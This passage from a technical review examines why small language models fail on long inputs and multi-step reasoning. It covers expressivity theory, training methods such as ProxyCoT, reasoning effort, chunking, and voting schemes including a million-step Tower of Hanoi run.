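Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed more intermediate steps, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any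 computer program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the construction used in the proofs, in which the intermediate tokens record the imitated machine's state and memory, and the transformer carries out the machine's steps one at a time.

In principle, even a small network can do very long computations if it can write out enough intermediate steps. In practice, those steps must fit into the context window, and the model must avoid errors along the way. The proofs also show only that suitable parameter values exist, and training may never produce them.

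Peng and colleagues also proved that, to follow a long series of lookups, a single layer needs a chain whose number of written steps is at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)). This bound again matters only at extreme sizes, because the series in their proof has √(n/(Hdp))/100 lookups. For the Llama layer, that is less than one lookup until the list has about 655 million entries.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how written steps affect performance on a problem that needs them. An icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. The network reads a series of these rotations and has to name the single rotation that has the same effect as the whole series. The order matters, so the network can't just count how often each rotation occurs. Small transformers trained to write down the running result after every rotation solved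 every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those results with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from random guessing. The filler gave the network just as many extra tokens, so the gain came from what the tokens contained.

### How close real failures come to the limits

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence of a depth limit in practice. He and colleagues trained other small transformers to solve the rotation problem without writing anything, using the correct running result at every position as the training signal. Networks with two layers tracked about 8 rotations before failing, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. For the two- and four-layer networks, this number stayed about the same however long the series was.

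Theorists expect any fixed number of layers to fail on a long enough series. This expectation rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class, NC¹. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still treated the conjecture as unproved in October 2026.

He and colleagues then described the rotation problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without a chain of thought, none scored above 3 percent at any length, even with only four rotations. These models have dozens of layers, yet a specially trained two-layer network can follow twice as many rotations.

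The models did equally badly on a version that works like turning a dial with 60 positions. The order of the turns doesn't matter, and the answer is their sum, with the count starting again after 60. In theory, a network of fixed depth can solve this version for any number of turns. He and colleagues regard the results on the original problem as confirming their theorems. Those results are consistent with the theorems, but the failures on the dial version must have another cause, which could also explain the failures on four rotations.

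Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against experiments on up to 19 tasks. They trained small transformers on each task separately and evaluated five pretrained language models with chain of thought switched off. No theory explained the whole pattern. Membership in TC⁰ correctly predicted the outcome for 10 of 19 tasks in the small transformers and for only 4 of 17 in the pretrained models. Most of the wrong predictions were for tasks in TC⁰ that the models failed.

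In one of these tasks, the model must decide whether a string of digits contains more ones than zeros. None of the pretrained models could do this reliably for 128 digits, but transformers with only four layers learned to do it for 256. A running count of the ones in 128 digits takes only 7 or 8 bits, while a single Llama-sized layer can pass on as many as 66,000. So the pretrained models failed far below the limit from the communication argument.

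Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (*Lost in Transmission*, 2025) found similar failures in GPT‑4o, Claude and Gemini. They suggest that language models can accurately pass only a small, constant amount of information from earlier to later text, which they call effective bandwidth. Their theory correctly predicts that models can look up a single item much more easily than trace paths through a graph. But the small transformers' success at comparing ones and zeros shows that this bandwidth isn't fixed by the architecture. It seems to depend on what a model learned during training.

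Small transformers sometimes fail to learn tasks that a transformer of fixed size can solve in theory, even when they are trained on those tasks. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, they couldn't learn to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, although the problem is in TC⁰. With strings of eight digits and 65,536 training examples, they got only 50 to 59 percent of the training examples right, where guessing would get about half. They also struggled with composition, learning a single lookup at every length tested, two successive lookups only for the shortest inputs, and three not at all.

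*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the same gap in many earlier experiments, where networks could represent a composition of functions but training repeatedly failed to find it. Theorists have tried to prove that such compositions are hard to learn. Their results typically show that some function in a large family is hard, but not whether the function a user needs is one of the hard ones.

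Making a model larger extends what it can do in a single pass. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on tasks where an early word depends on a later one. For instance, to write "an" before "accountant", a model must already have selected "accountant". Larger models did this better, but even they seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

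The gain from size can be very small. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used graphs in which several paths of equal length lead away from a starting node. The model is given the end of one path and has to name the first node on it without writing any intermediate steps. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained only on final answers, learned to search up to three steps ahead. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters learned to search four or five steps ahead. The largest has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but searched only two steps further. The researchers couldn't train GPT‑5.4, so they tested it with a few worked examples instead, and it searched seven steps ahead.

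None of these numbers is a limit of the architecture. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers searched at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. In their own experiments, large models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than chance, while models trained on five-step problems went on to solve some eight-step problems. So the networks could do the longer search, but training only on the longer problems didn't teach them how.

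## Whether training or longer thinking can make up for size

In the graph-search experiments, models failed at searches that even small transformers had learned to do with different training. Small models may likewise handle long inputs badly because of how developers trained them, in which case better training should close much of the gap. Two versions of Qwen3 4B differ by 24 points on long documents, even though they are the same size. The other option is to let a model write a longer chain of thought without retraining it.

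### Learning from a short extract

The best evidence that training can make up for size comes from a training method called ProxyCoT. In *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026) applied it to two models with 4 billion parameters each, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Their main test, SciTrek, consists of questions about collections of scientific articles, such as what the smallest number of authors on any article is. The articles for each question average 83,000 tokens in total, but an extract of about 660 tokens, listing facts such as titles and author counts, is enough to answer it.

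As released, Qwen3-4B answered 67 percent of the questions correctly from the extract and 31 percent from the full articles. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 86 and 49 percent. Each model lost between 36 and 37 points when it worked from the full articles.

ProxyCoT trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to answer questions from the extracts by reinforcement learning. It writes eight solutions to each question, and training makes solutions with correct answers more likely. The researchers then collect the chains of thought that the trained model writes from the extracts. In the second stage, the model learns to reproduce those chains of thought from the full articles, so it has to find the facts that the extracts had supplied.

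| Model and training | Score from extract | Score from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, as released | 67.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, first stage only | 91.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, second stage only | 77.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages | 88.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, as released | 34.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, first stage only | 88.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, second stage only | 65.2 | 37.3 |
| Gemma3-4B, both stages | 69.8 | 43.7 |
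| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, as released | 85.6 | 48.8 |

After both stages, Qwen3-4B came within 3 points of a model with almost 60 times as many parameters. The first stage alone raised its score on extracts by 24 points but didn't improve its score on full articles. Better reasoning therefore didn't help Qwen3-4B with long inputs until it was also trained to do that reasoning on long inputs.

The quality of the examples also mattered. Qwen3-4B scored 31.6 percent, hardly better than before, after learning from chains of thought that the 235B model wrote from the full articles. It scored 38.8 percent when the 235B model wrote them from the extracts instead. Reinforcement learning directly on the full articles gave 32.9 percent.

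This comparison is between a small model with special training and a large model without it. The same training would probably improve the large model too. After training, Qwen3-4B still scored 42 points lower on the full articles than on the extract, a larger drop than before training. The original model wrote 1,744 tokens on average and the trained one 617, so if the stated limit of 2,048 output tokens applied to every run, part of the gain may come from the trained model finishing within the limit more often.

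On a second test, which pairs general-knowledge questions with about 78,000 tokens of encyclopedia articles, ProxyCoT raised Qwen3-4B's score from 44.5 to 52.7 percent. That is slightly above Qwen3-235B-Thinking (50.7) but well below Qwen3-235B-Instruct (60.8), which doesn't produce a long chain of thought.

The trained models also improved on documents from another benchmark. Qwen3-4B rose from 25 to 43 points out of 100 on academic papers, but only from 38 to 41 on financial reports. The method depends on good extracts. Accuracy after the first stage was 92 percent with the prepared facts, but 25 percent when Li, Saparina and colleagues instead took titles, author names and reference lists directly from the articles.

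### Extending the window before teaching reasoning

A model reads its own chain of thought as it writes, so trouble with long inputs can harm its reasoning even when the question is short. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a context window of about 8,000 tokens. They made versions of the model by multiplying one number in the formula that encodes token positions, so that large distances between tokens look more like the shorter ones in its training data. They fine-tuned each version on the same worked solutions to maths problems, some up to 8,000 tokens long and others up to 16,000.

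The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The retrieval score comes from a needle-in-a-haystack test in which a repetitive, broken answer scores minus one.

| Multiplier | Retrieval score at 32K tokens | Maths before fine-tuning | Maths after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.4 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 20.4 | 57.0 |
| 16 | 77 | 17.3 | 59.4 |
| 64 | 35 | 14.2 | 57.8 |

Changing the position formula made the model worse at maths at first, but better after fine-tuning on the worked solutions. The unmodified model had an effective context length of about 9,000 tokens, but after fine-tuning it wrote 12,000 tokens per problem on average, so a typical solution ran past the length it could use reliably.

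A multiplier of 4 raised the effective length to 21,000 tokens and produced almost half of the total gain, although retrieval at 32,000 tokens barely improved. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from making the effective length long enough to fit the model's own solutions. Retrieval and maths both got worse again with multipliers above 16.

The gain was larger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with a window of only 4,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues changed its position formula and blended in some of the parameters of a related model with a window of a million tokens. These changes raised its score after fine-tuning from 85.0 to 88.7 percent on MATH500 and from 15 to 28 percent on problems from the AIME competition. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was already fairly good at retrieval, gained only about one point on MATH500.

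These models improved without getting larger, so their size hadn't been what limited them. But all the questions were short, and the experiments don't show whether the same change would help a small model reason over a long document.

### Whether small models can learn from long reasoning

Both methods rely on examples of good reasoning, and a small model may be unable to learn from some of them. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One version of each model learned from long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that reflects on its own work, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

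| Model | After long solutions | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
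| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Every model with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better after training on the short solutions, and every larger model did better after training on the long ones. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and attribute it to small models' limited learning capacity. Some of the differences are tiny, and a single problem on the 30-question AIME test changes the average by 0.7 points. Still, the pattern is the same in both model families.

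Two of their other results suggest that size isn't the whole cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so part of the difficulty may be a lack of mathematical knowledge. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when a fifth of its training solutions were long and the rest short, better than with either kind alone. This suggests it could learn something from long reasoning when most of its training solutions were short.

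Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. They repeated the experiment with the Qwen models and also reported each model's score before training. Most of the models scored lower after training than before, whichever solutions they learned from, so the original experiment had mostly measured which kind of training lowered scores less.

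Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which training would help. They chose 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers, the large models that supply the solutions, scored on average over 30 points higher than the small models trained on those solutions. They also used every correct teacher solution. The original experiment had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the stronger teacher's extra correct solutions.

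Training consistently helped on ten of the 15 tasks, and the smallest models learned better from short reasoning than from long on only two of those. One of the two is a state-tracking task with seven objects that change places. In a separate comparison, the smallest models did better with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one on eight of 11 tasks. But the test sets were small, and when the researchers repeated four representative tasks with three random seeds, no such advantage appeared reliably.

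The evidence for a fixed limit at about 3 billion parameters is therefore weak. Small models sometimes learn more from simpler examples, but this depends on the task, their earlier training and the mix of examples. None of these experiments tested long inputs.

### What training on longer windows costs

Training on longer texts has a drawback. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of long books. They trained several versions of each model, cutting the same books into pieces of 512 tokens for the first, 1,024 for the next, and so on up to 32,768. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of training steps.

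Scores on tests of general language understanding and on multiple-choice questions rose until the training window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. For predicting ordinary text, the best window was about 8,192 tokens. Models of all four sizes showed this rise and fall.

The proposed explanation is that a model that can look something up in its input has less reason to store it in its parameters. Uzunoglu and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let I(k, ρ) be the smallest amount of information about a task that the parameters must hold to keep the average error at or below ρ when the model sees k tokens. If m is larger than k, then

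I(m, ρ) ≤ I(k, ρ),

because a model that sees m tokens can always ignore the extra ones and do what the other model does. The inequality shows only that a model with a longer window could manage with less stored knowledge. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents attached, and varied how many of the documents came from the question's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better on new questions that came with helpful documents, but worse when there were no documents, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer.

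These results show that training a small model on ever longer windows may worsen its performance on short questions. They don't show that size limits performance on long inputs, because the decline appeared at every size. The tests after the first experiment also supplied no long context, so any gain in reading long texts would not have shown up. The largest model in that experiment had less than a fifth as many parameters as the models in the ProxyCoT study, and the best window for larger models is unknown.

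### Longer thinking when every line matters

Users usually can't retrain a model, but with many models they can choose how long the model thinks before answering. On long inputs, thinking longer sometimes improves the answers and sometimes makes them worse. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) found that it helped little on tasks that require tallying facts across the whole input. The synthetic part of their benchmark consists of many short texts, such as phone messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. A question might be which category is the most common, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. No single text is hard to classify, but nearly all of them affect the answer.

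Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, at low and high reasoning effort. High effort helped on short inputs. Beyond 64,000 tokens it made little difference, and at 256,000 it did slightly worse than low effort. They suggest that high effort encourages the model to write out a label for every text, which works only while there is enough room for all the labels.

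A model that writes about each text in a long input can quickly run out of room for thinking. If each text takes 60 tokens, a 64,000-token input holds about 1,000 texts and a 256,000-token input about 4,000. If the model writes 20 tokens about each text, it needs about 20,000 tokens for the first input and 80,000 for the second, before it counts anything or checks its work.

Even on inputs of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost always used up its limit of 256,000 output tokens without giving an answer, and it scored zero at every input length. The Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, averaged 41 percent. The two versions scored 20 and 23 percent on the second part of the benchmark, which has questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. So the thinking model could finish when fewer lines were relevant to the question.

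Much larger models have the same trouble. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on the synthetic part, and 56 percent of its chains of thought contained no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of output tokens on 64 percent of the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens. These failures reflect how a model uses its output tokens, which seems to depend more on training than on size. On LEAPS, the state-tracking and pattern-learning benchmark, thinking models also often scored lower than their base versions.

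At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored much lower overall than the older GPT-5 on the synthetic questions because it attempted only 32 percent of them, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent. GPT-5.2 did get a larger share of its attempted questions right (53 percent against 45).

### Longer thinking with a manual or a rule book

Longer thinking gave better results on CL-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark described earlier that uses group chats and personal notes. Its inputs contain information that models are unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an imaginary drone system. The model has to learn the rules from the input and apply them to a case. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared high and low reasoning effort in three leading models, and versions with and without reasoning in six others.

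Most models improved with more reasoning, but only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7 percent of tasks, up from 21.2 percent, and Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points, the most of any model. GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse in several categories. For inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, the difference between high and low effort was often minimal. The difference grew with input length, and more models clearly benefited above 32,000 tokens.

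The two benchmarks therefore show opposite trends, but they mostly cover different lengths. The longest CL-bench input has 65,000 tokens and the average is about 10,000, so almost all of its inputs are shorter than the length at which GPT-5-nano stopped benefiting from extra effort. We don't know whether the advantage on CL-bench would keep growing at 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

The tasks also need different amounts of written reasoning. In the tallying tasks, the number of texts to classify grows with the input, so a complete chain of thought must grow too. A longer drone manual contains more rules, but a delivery may involve only a few of them. The model can use extra thinking to find the relevant rules and check that its answer obeys them. In one failed answer, Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use a nonexistent command but left out a required airspace clearance request described in the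 manual. It could have caught the omission by checking the manual again.

Finally, the effort experiment on the tallying tasks used one small model, while Dou and colleagues tested only leading models. Large models may make better use of extra thinking on long inputs than small ones. Testing this would require running small and large models on both kinds of task at the same effort settings.

### Comparing sizes on equal terms

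To isolate the effect of size, a developer would train models of several sizes with the same data, training method and context window. The developer would then test them on the same tasks at several input lengths, giving each model the same thinking budget. The tasks would have to be easy enough that even the smallest model scored well on short inputs, so that any drop on longer ones could be measured.

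Existing studies each meet only some of these conditions. The three Yi models had matching training, but they date from 2024, before the long chains of thought of current reasoning models. Uzunoglu and colleagues matched the training exactly, but their largest model had 750 million parameters and they didn't test it on long inputs. OpenAI measured the accuracy of its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, but it used short maths and science questions.

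Bertsch and colleagues' results for the Olmo models come closest to the full comparison. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and each size has a Think version trained for reasoning and an Instruct version that answers more directly. The table gives their scores on the synthetic tallying tasks.

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B Instruct | 29.9 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 21.5 |
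| Olmo 32B Instruct | 42.3 | 38.4 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| Olmo 7B Think | 46.4 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| Olmo 32B Think | 59.0 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 |

At 8,000 tokens, the 32B model leads the 7B model by 12 or 13 points in both the Instruct and Think versions. By 64,000 tokens that lead has almost vanished, while the Think models are still 12 to 13 points ahead of the Instruct models. The 7B Think model also beats the 32B Instruct model at every length, so on this task training for reasoning more than makes up for having less than a quarter of the parameters.

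The result was the opposite on the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, where larger models scored higher but thinking didn't help. On single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens, both 32B models scored about 31 percent and both 7B models scored between 22 and 24 percent.

The 7B models are Olmo 3 and the 32B models are Olmo 3.1, so they may differ in training as well as size. The Instruct scores at 64,000 tokens may also be close to chance, which would hide any remaining advantage of size. The Think and Instruct models differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the extra thinking.

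Giving models the same thinking budget in tokens is the right way to measure the effect of size, but comparing them at equal computation is also useful for choosing between them. If we ignore attention, the computation needed to write a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 7B model can write between four and five times as many tokens as a 32B model with the same computation. The smaller model could therefore do better at equal computation even if it does worse at equal length.

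## When many calls to a weak model succeed where one call fails

A small model uses less computation per token than a large one, and the savings can go toward extra calls as well as longer thinking. One option is chunking, which makes each call easier by splitting a long input into pieces, processing each piece in a separate call and merging the results. Another is to repeat the original task many times and take the most common answer.

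### Three sources of loss

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* splits the accuracy lost to chunking into three parts, by cause. The calls that read the chunks, which the paper calls workers, can misread them. The call that merges their reports, the manager, can merge correct reports wrongly. Even if every call does its job perfectly, the reports may leave out something the answer depends on.

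Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list. One worker reads 3, 5 and 14, and another reads 9, 20 and 31. If each returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 5 and 20. That isn't enough to confirm that 5 is right, because the smallest number in the other chunk could be 4. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 5, 9 and 20 and can pick out 5. This works however the list is split. Only one number in the list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be among the two smallest in its chunk.

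In the paper's system, a separate call to a planner model rewrites the question this way before the workers start. The planner was Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large model.

The researchers express the three parts as ratios of scores. Let S₀ be the score of a correct answer, S₁ the best score that any manager could get from perfect worker reports, S₂ the actual manager's score with perfect reports, and S₃ the score of the whole system. Then

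S₃/S₀ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × (S₃/S₂).

If the four scores are 1, 0.9, 0.72 and 0.54, the system keeps 90 percent of the score after losing what the reports leave out, 80 percent of that after merging, and 75 percent of that after the workers' mistakes. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total loss of 0.62 is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.29. In practice, nobody has perfect reports to test the manager with, so the researchers inferred which loss dominates from how the score changed with chunk size.

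### Whether weak models must eventually overtake a strong one

The paper also claims that, beyond some input length, a chunked system of weak models always beats a single call to a strong model. The proof makes two assumptions. One is that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with the input length T, so that the loss divided by T grows without limit. The other is that each chunk adds at most a fixed loss c to the chunked system, including its share of the merging errors. With chunks of ℓ tokens there are T/ℓ chunks, so the chunked system loses at most

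cT/ℓ.

A quantity that grows faster than linearly eventually exceeds any linear one, so the strong model must fall behind at some length.

As an invented example, let x be the input length in chunks of 32,000 tokens. If the strong model loses 0.1x² and the chunked system loses 0.2x, the losses are equal at x = 2, or 64,000 tokens. The chunked system loses less on longer inputs.

However, the strong model's loss can't keep growing on a multiple-choice test. With four options, random guessing scores 25 percent, which is a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Unless the model does much worse than guessing, its loss stops there, and the loss divided by T then shrinks towards zero. In the example, the strong model falls to chance at about 119,000 tokens, where the chunked system still scores 47 percent. The chunked system falls to chance at about 222,000 tokens, so it is ahead only between 64,000 and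 222,000 tokens. A chunked system whose loss levels off early could stay ahead for longer, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

In the paper's tests, Llama-3.2-3B had to look up a value in a long list. Its score fell from 24 percent with 32,000 tokens to 1 percent with 64,000, and stayed at 1 percent with 128,000. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on this task at every length, so no system could score higher.

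On a harder task, finding a number of a given rank in a list, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54 percent at 64,000 tokens to 33 percent at 128,000. Its loss rose from 0.62 to 1.11, slightly less than double, as the length doubled. But GPT-4o got a third of even the shortest lists wrong. If we subtract the loss on those lists, the remaining loss more than tripled, from 0.22 to 0.71. Whether the loss grows faster than linearly therefore depends on whether we subtract this baseline, and tests that end at 128,000 tokens can't show how it grows as length increases without limit.

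### Six tasks in chunks

The researchers tested whether chunking helps at the lengths people use, giving the model six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The table compares one call with the best result from chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but open questions are scored by F1 and summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, chunked | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, chunked |
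|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Finding a number by rank | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 |
| Summaries | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Naming a hidden character | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

On the number task, both chunked models beat a single call to the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 33 percent. So a weaker model with chunking can beat a single call to a stronger one, at least at this length. Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the results slightly overstates how well chunking works. But when the researchers chose the size by testing each candidate size on only five documents, the system usually did as well or nearly as well.

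Chunking didn't help with the hidden-character task, in which the name of one speaker in a long script is masked and the model has to work out who it is from how the characters talk to one another. Llama did better with larger chunks, scoring 4 percent with 1,000-token chunks and 17 percent with 64,000-token chunks. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference. The task is hard for these models with or without chunking, since a single call scored only 18 or 19 percent.

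An extra round of calls can sometimes recover what parallel workers leave out. In the earlier example of John's mother, a worker with the list of professions would have to return the whole list. If another call has already supplied the name "Helen", the worker needs to return only one word. The amount of information lost through chunking depends on the order of the calls as well as on the task.

### Periscope

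Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues (2026), in *Periscope*, tested a way of chunking that needs no planner and no written reports. It splits the text into chunks of 500 tokens and puts every chunk into two groups. With nine chunks, one set of groups consists of neighbours (1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9) and the other of chunks spread across the text (1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9). The model reads each group in a separate call, together with a multiple-choice question that has "Unsure" as an extra option. Each answer gets the score

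ln(probability of the answer / probability of "Unsure").

If the same answer scores high in both group 4-5-6 and group 3-6-9, the evidence is probably in chunk 6, the only one they share. The method adds each chunk's two scores, selects the chunks with the highest totals, and has the model answer from those in a final call. A text of 262,000 tokens takes 46 calls of about 11,500 tokens each, plus the final one.

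On LongBench v2, a set of 503 four-option questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, Qwen3.5-4B scored 41.9 percent with this method. It scored the same in a single call with its best window size, 131,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly lower with the method (52.7 percent) than in a single call (55.9 percent).

The method did better on questions about whole novels, where it raised the 4B model's score from 77.3 to 82.1 percent. Most of this gain seems to come from text that didn't fit into a single call. On the 79 novels of up to 131,000 tokens, a single call with a window of that size scored 82.3 percent and the method scored 78.5. On the 150 longer novels, the single call received only the beginning of each novel and scored 70.0 percent, while the method scored 84.0.

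On LongBench v2, the 4B model with the method still scored 9 to 24 points lower than a single call to the 27B model at every range of lengths. On texts of more than a million tokens, it scored 39 percent and the 27B model scored 52 percent, even though the 27B model received only the first 262,000 tokens. Only 33 questions were about texts that long, but the gap didn't appear to narrow on the shorter ones either.

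The 4B model was more useful when it selected chunks for the 27B model to answer from. The 27B model then scored 49.1 percent, compared with 45.5 percent when a conventional search system selected the chunks.

Periscope works only for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. It also scored lower than a single call on questions that require combining several documents, by 6 points with the 4B model and 9 with the 27B. Eltahir and colleagues switched off the models' chain of thought throughout, so both methods might score higher with it.

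They also tested Chain of Agents, an older method in which each call reads the next part of the text and passes on a written summary. With the 4B model it scored 32.0 percent, 10 points less than Periscope. Each call writes its summary before the model has seen the rest of the text, so it may leave out a detail that only becomes important later.

### A million moves without a mistake

A long computation can be split by step instead of by position in a text. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) does this for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model of undisclosed size that doesn't produce a long chain of thought by default. Each call received the rules, a method for finding the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the new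 position, which were passed to the next call. The researchers left out all earlier moves and positions, which kept the model's context short.

The error rate was around one in a thousand for most answers. At that rate, there is practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for every move and accepted one only when it led every other answer by three votes.

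To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance of choosing the right move is therefore

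1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes would give a 35 percent chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and a lead of three would give a 99.9 percent chance. A model that is right only 60 percent of the time would need a lead of 42, or about 210 votes per move, for a 95 percent chance. No lead is enough for a model that is right 50 percent of the time or less.

The system completed the puzzle without error, but its votes weren't fully independent. On one move, the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, and it took 18 votes for the right answer to get far enough ahead. Meyerson and colleagues had expected some errors to repeat, so they discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. They found that discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

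Larger reasoning models would have been a poor choice here because they cost more per token and their error rates on single moves weren't much lower. The open model gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, had the lowest projected cost, but Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini because the service that runs it was more reliable.

The experiment tests only whether a model can carry out a known method. The prompt tells the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Even so, the result shows that a weak model can fail on a long puzzle because of how the work is arranged, since the same kind of model can finish the puzzle when each call makes a single move.

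### More tries at the whole problem

A user who doesn't know how to split a problem can still have the model attempt it several times. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 5 percent, 50 tries give a 92 percent chance. If p is zero, more tries don't help at all.

One good answer among 50 is useful only if someone can recognise it. A programmer can run tests on 50 versions of a program, and a computer can check every move of a puzzle solution. Summaries and legal arguments often have no such test. If the user picks an answer at random, the chance of a good one is still 5 percent.

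Majority voting doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer, but it can make a weak model worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question nine times, with independent errors. The majority is right 73 percent of the time if each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, but 27 percent of the time if that chance is 40 percent. On questions with more options, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.

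A model's average accuracy doesn't show how much voting will help. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly on half of a yes-or-no test, and a 40 percent chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60 percent. Taking the majority answer from nine calls raises accuracy to 98 percent on the easier half but lowers it to 27 percent on the harder half, so the average rises to only about 62 percent.

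### Voting compared with discussion

Models can also read one another's answers before they vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested whether this is better than collecting more answers, using 23 open models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters. In the main experiment, three copies of a model answered a question separately, read each other's answers, and revised their own in two further rounds. The majority answer after the last round became the group's answer. They call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" is a clearer name because no copy has to defend a particular side and there is no judge.

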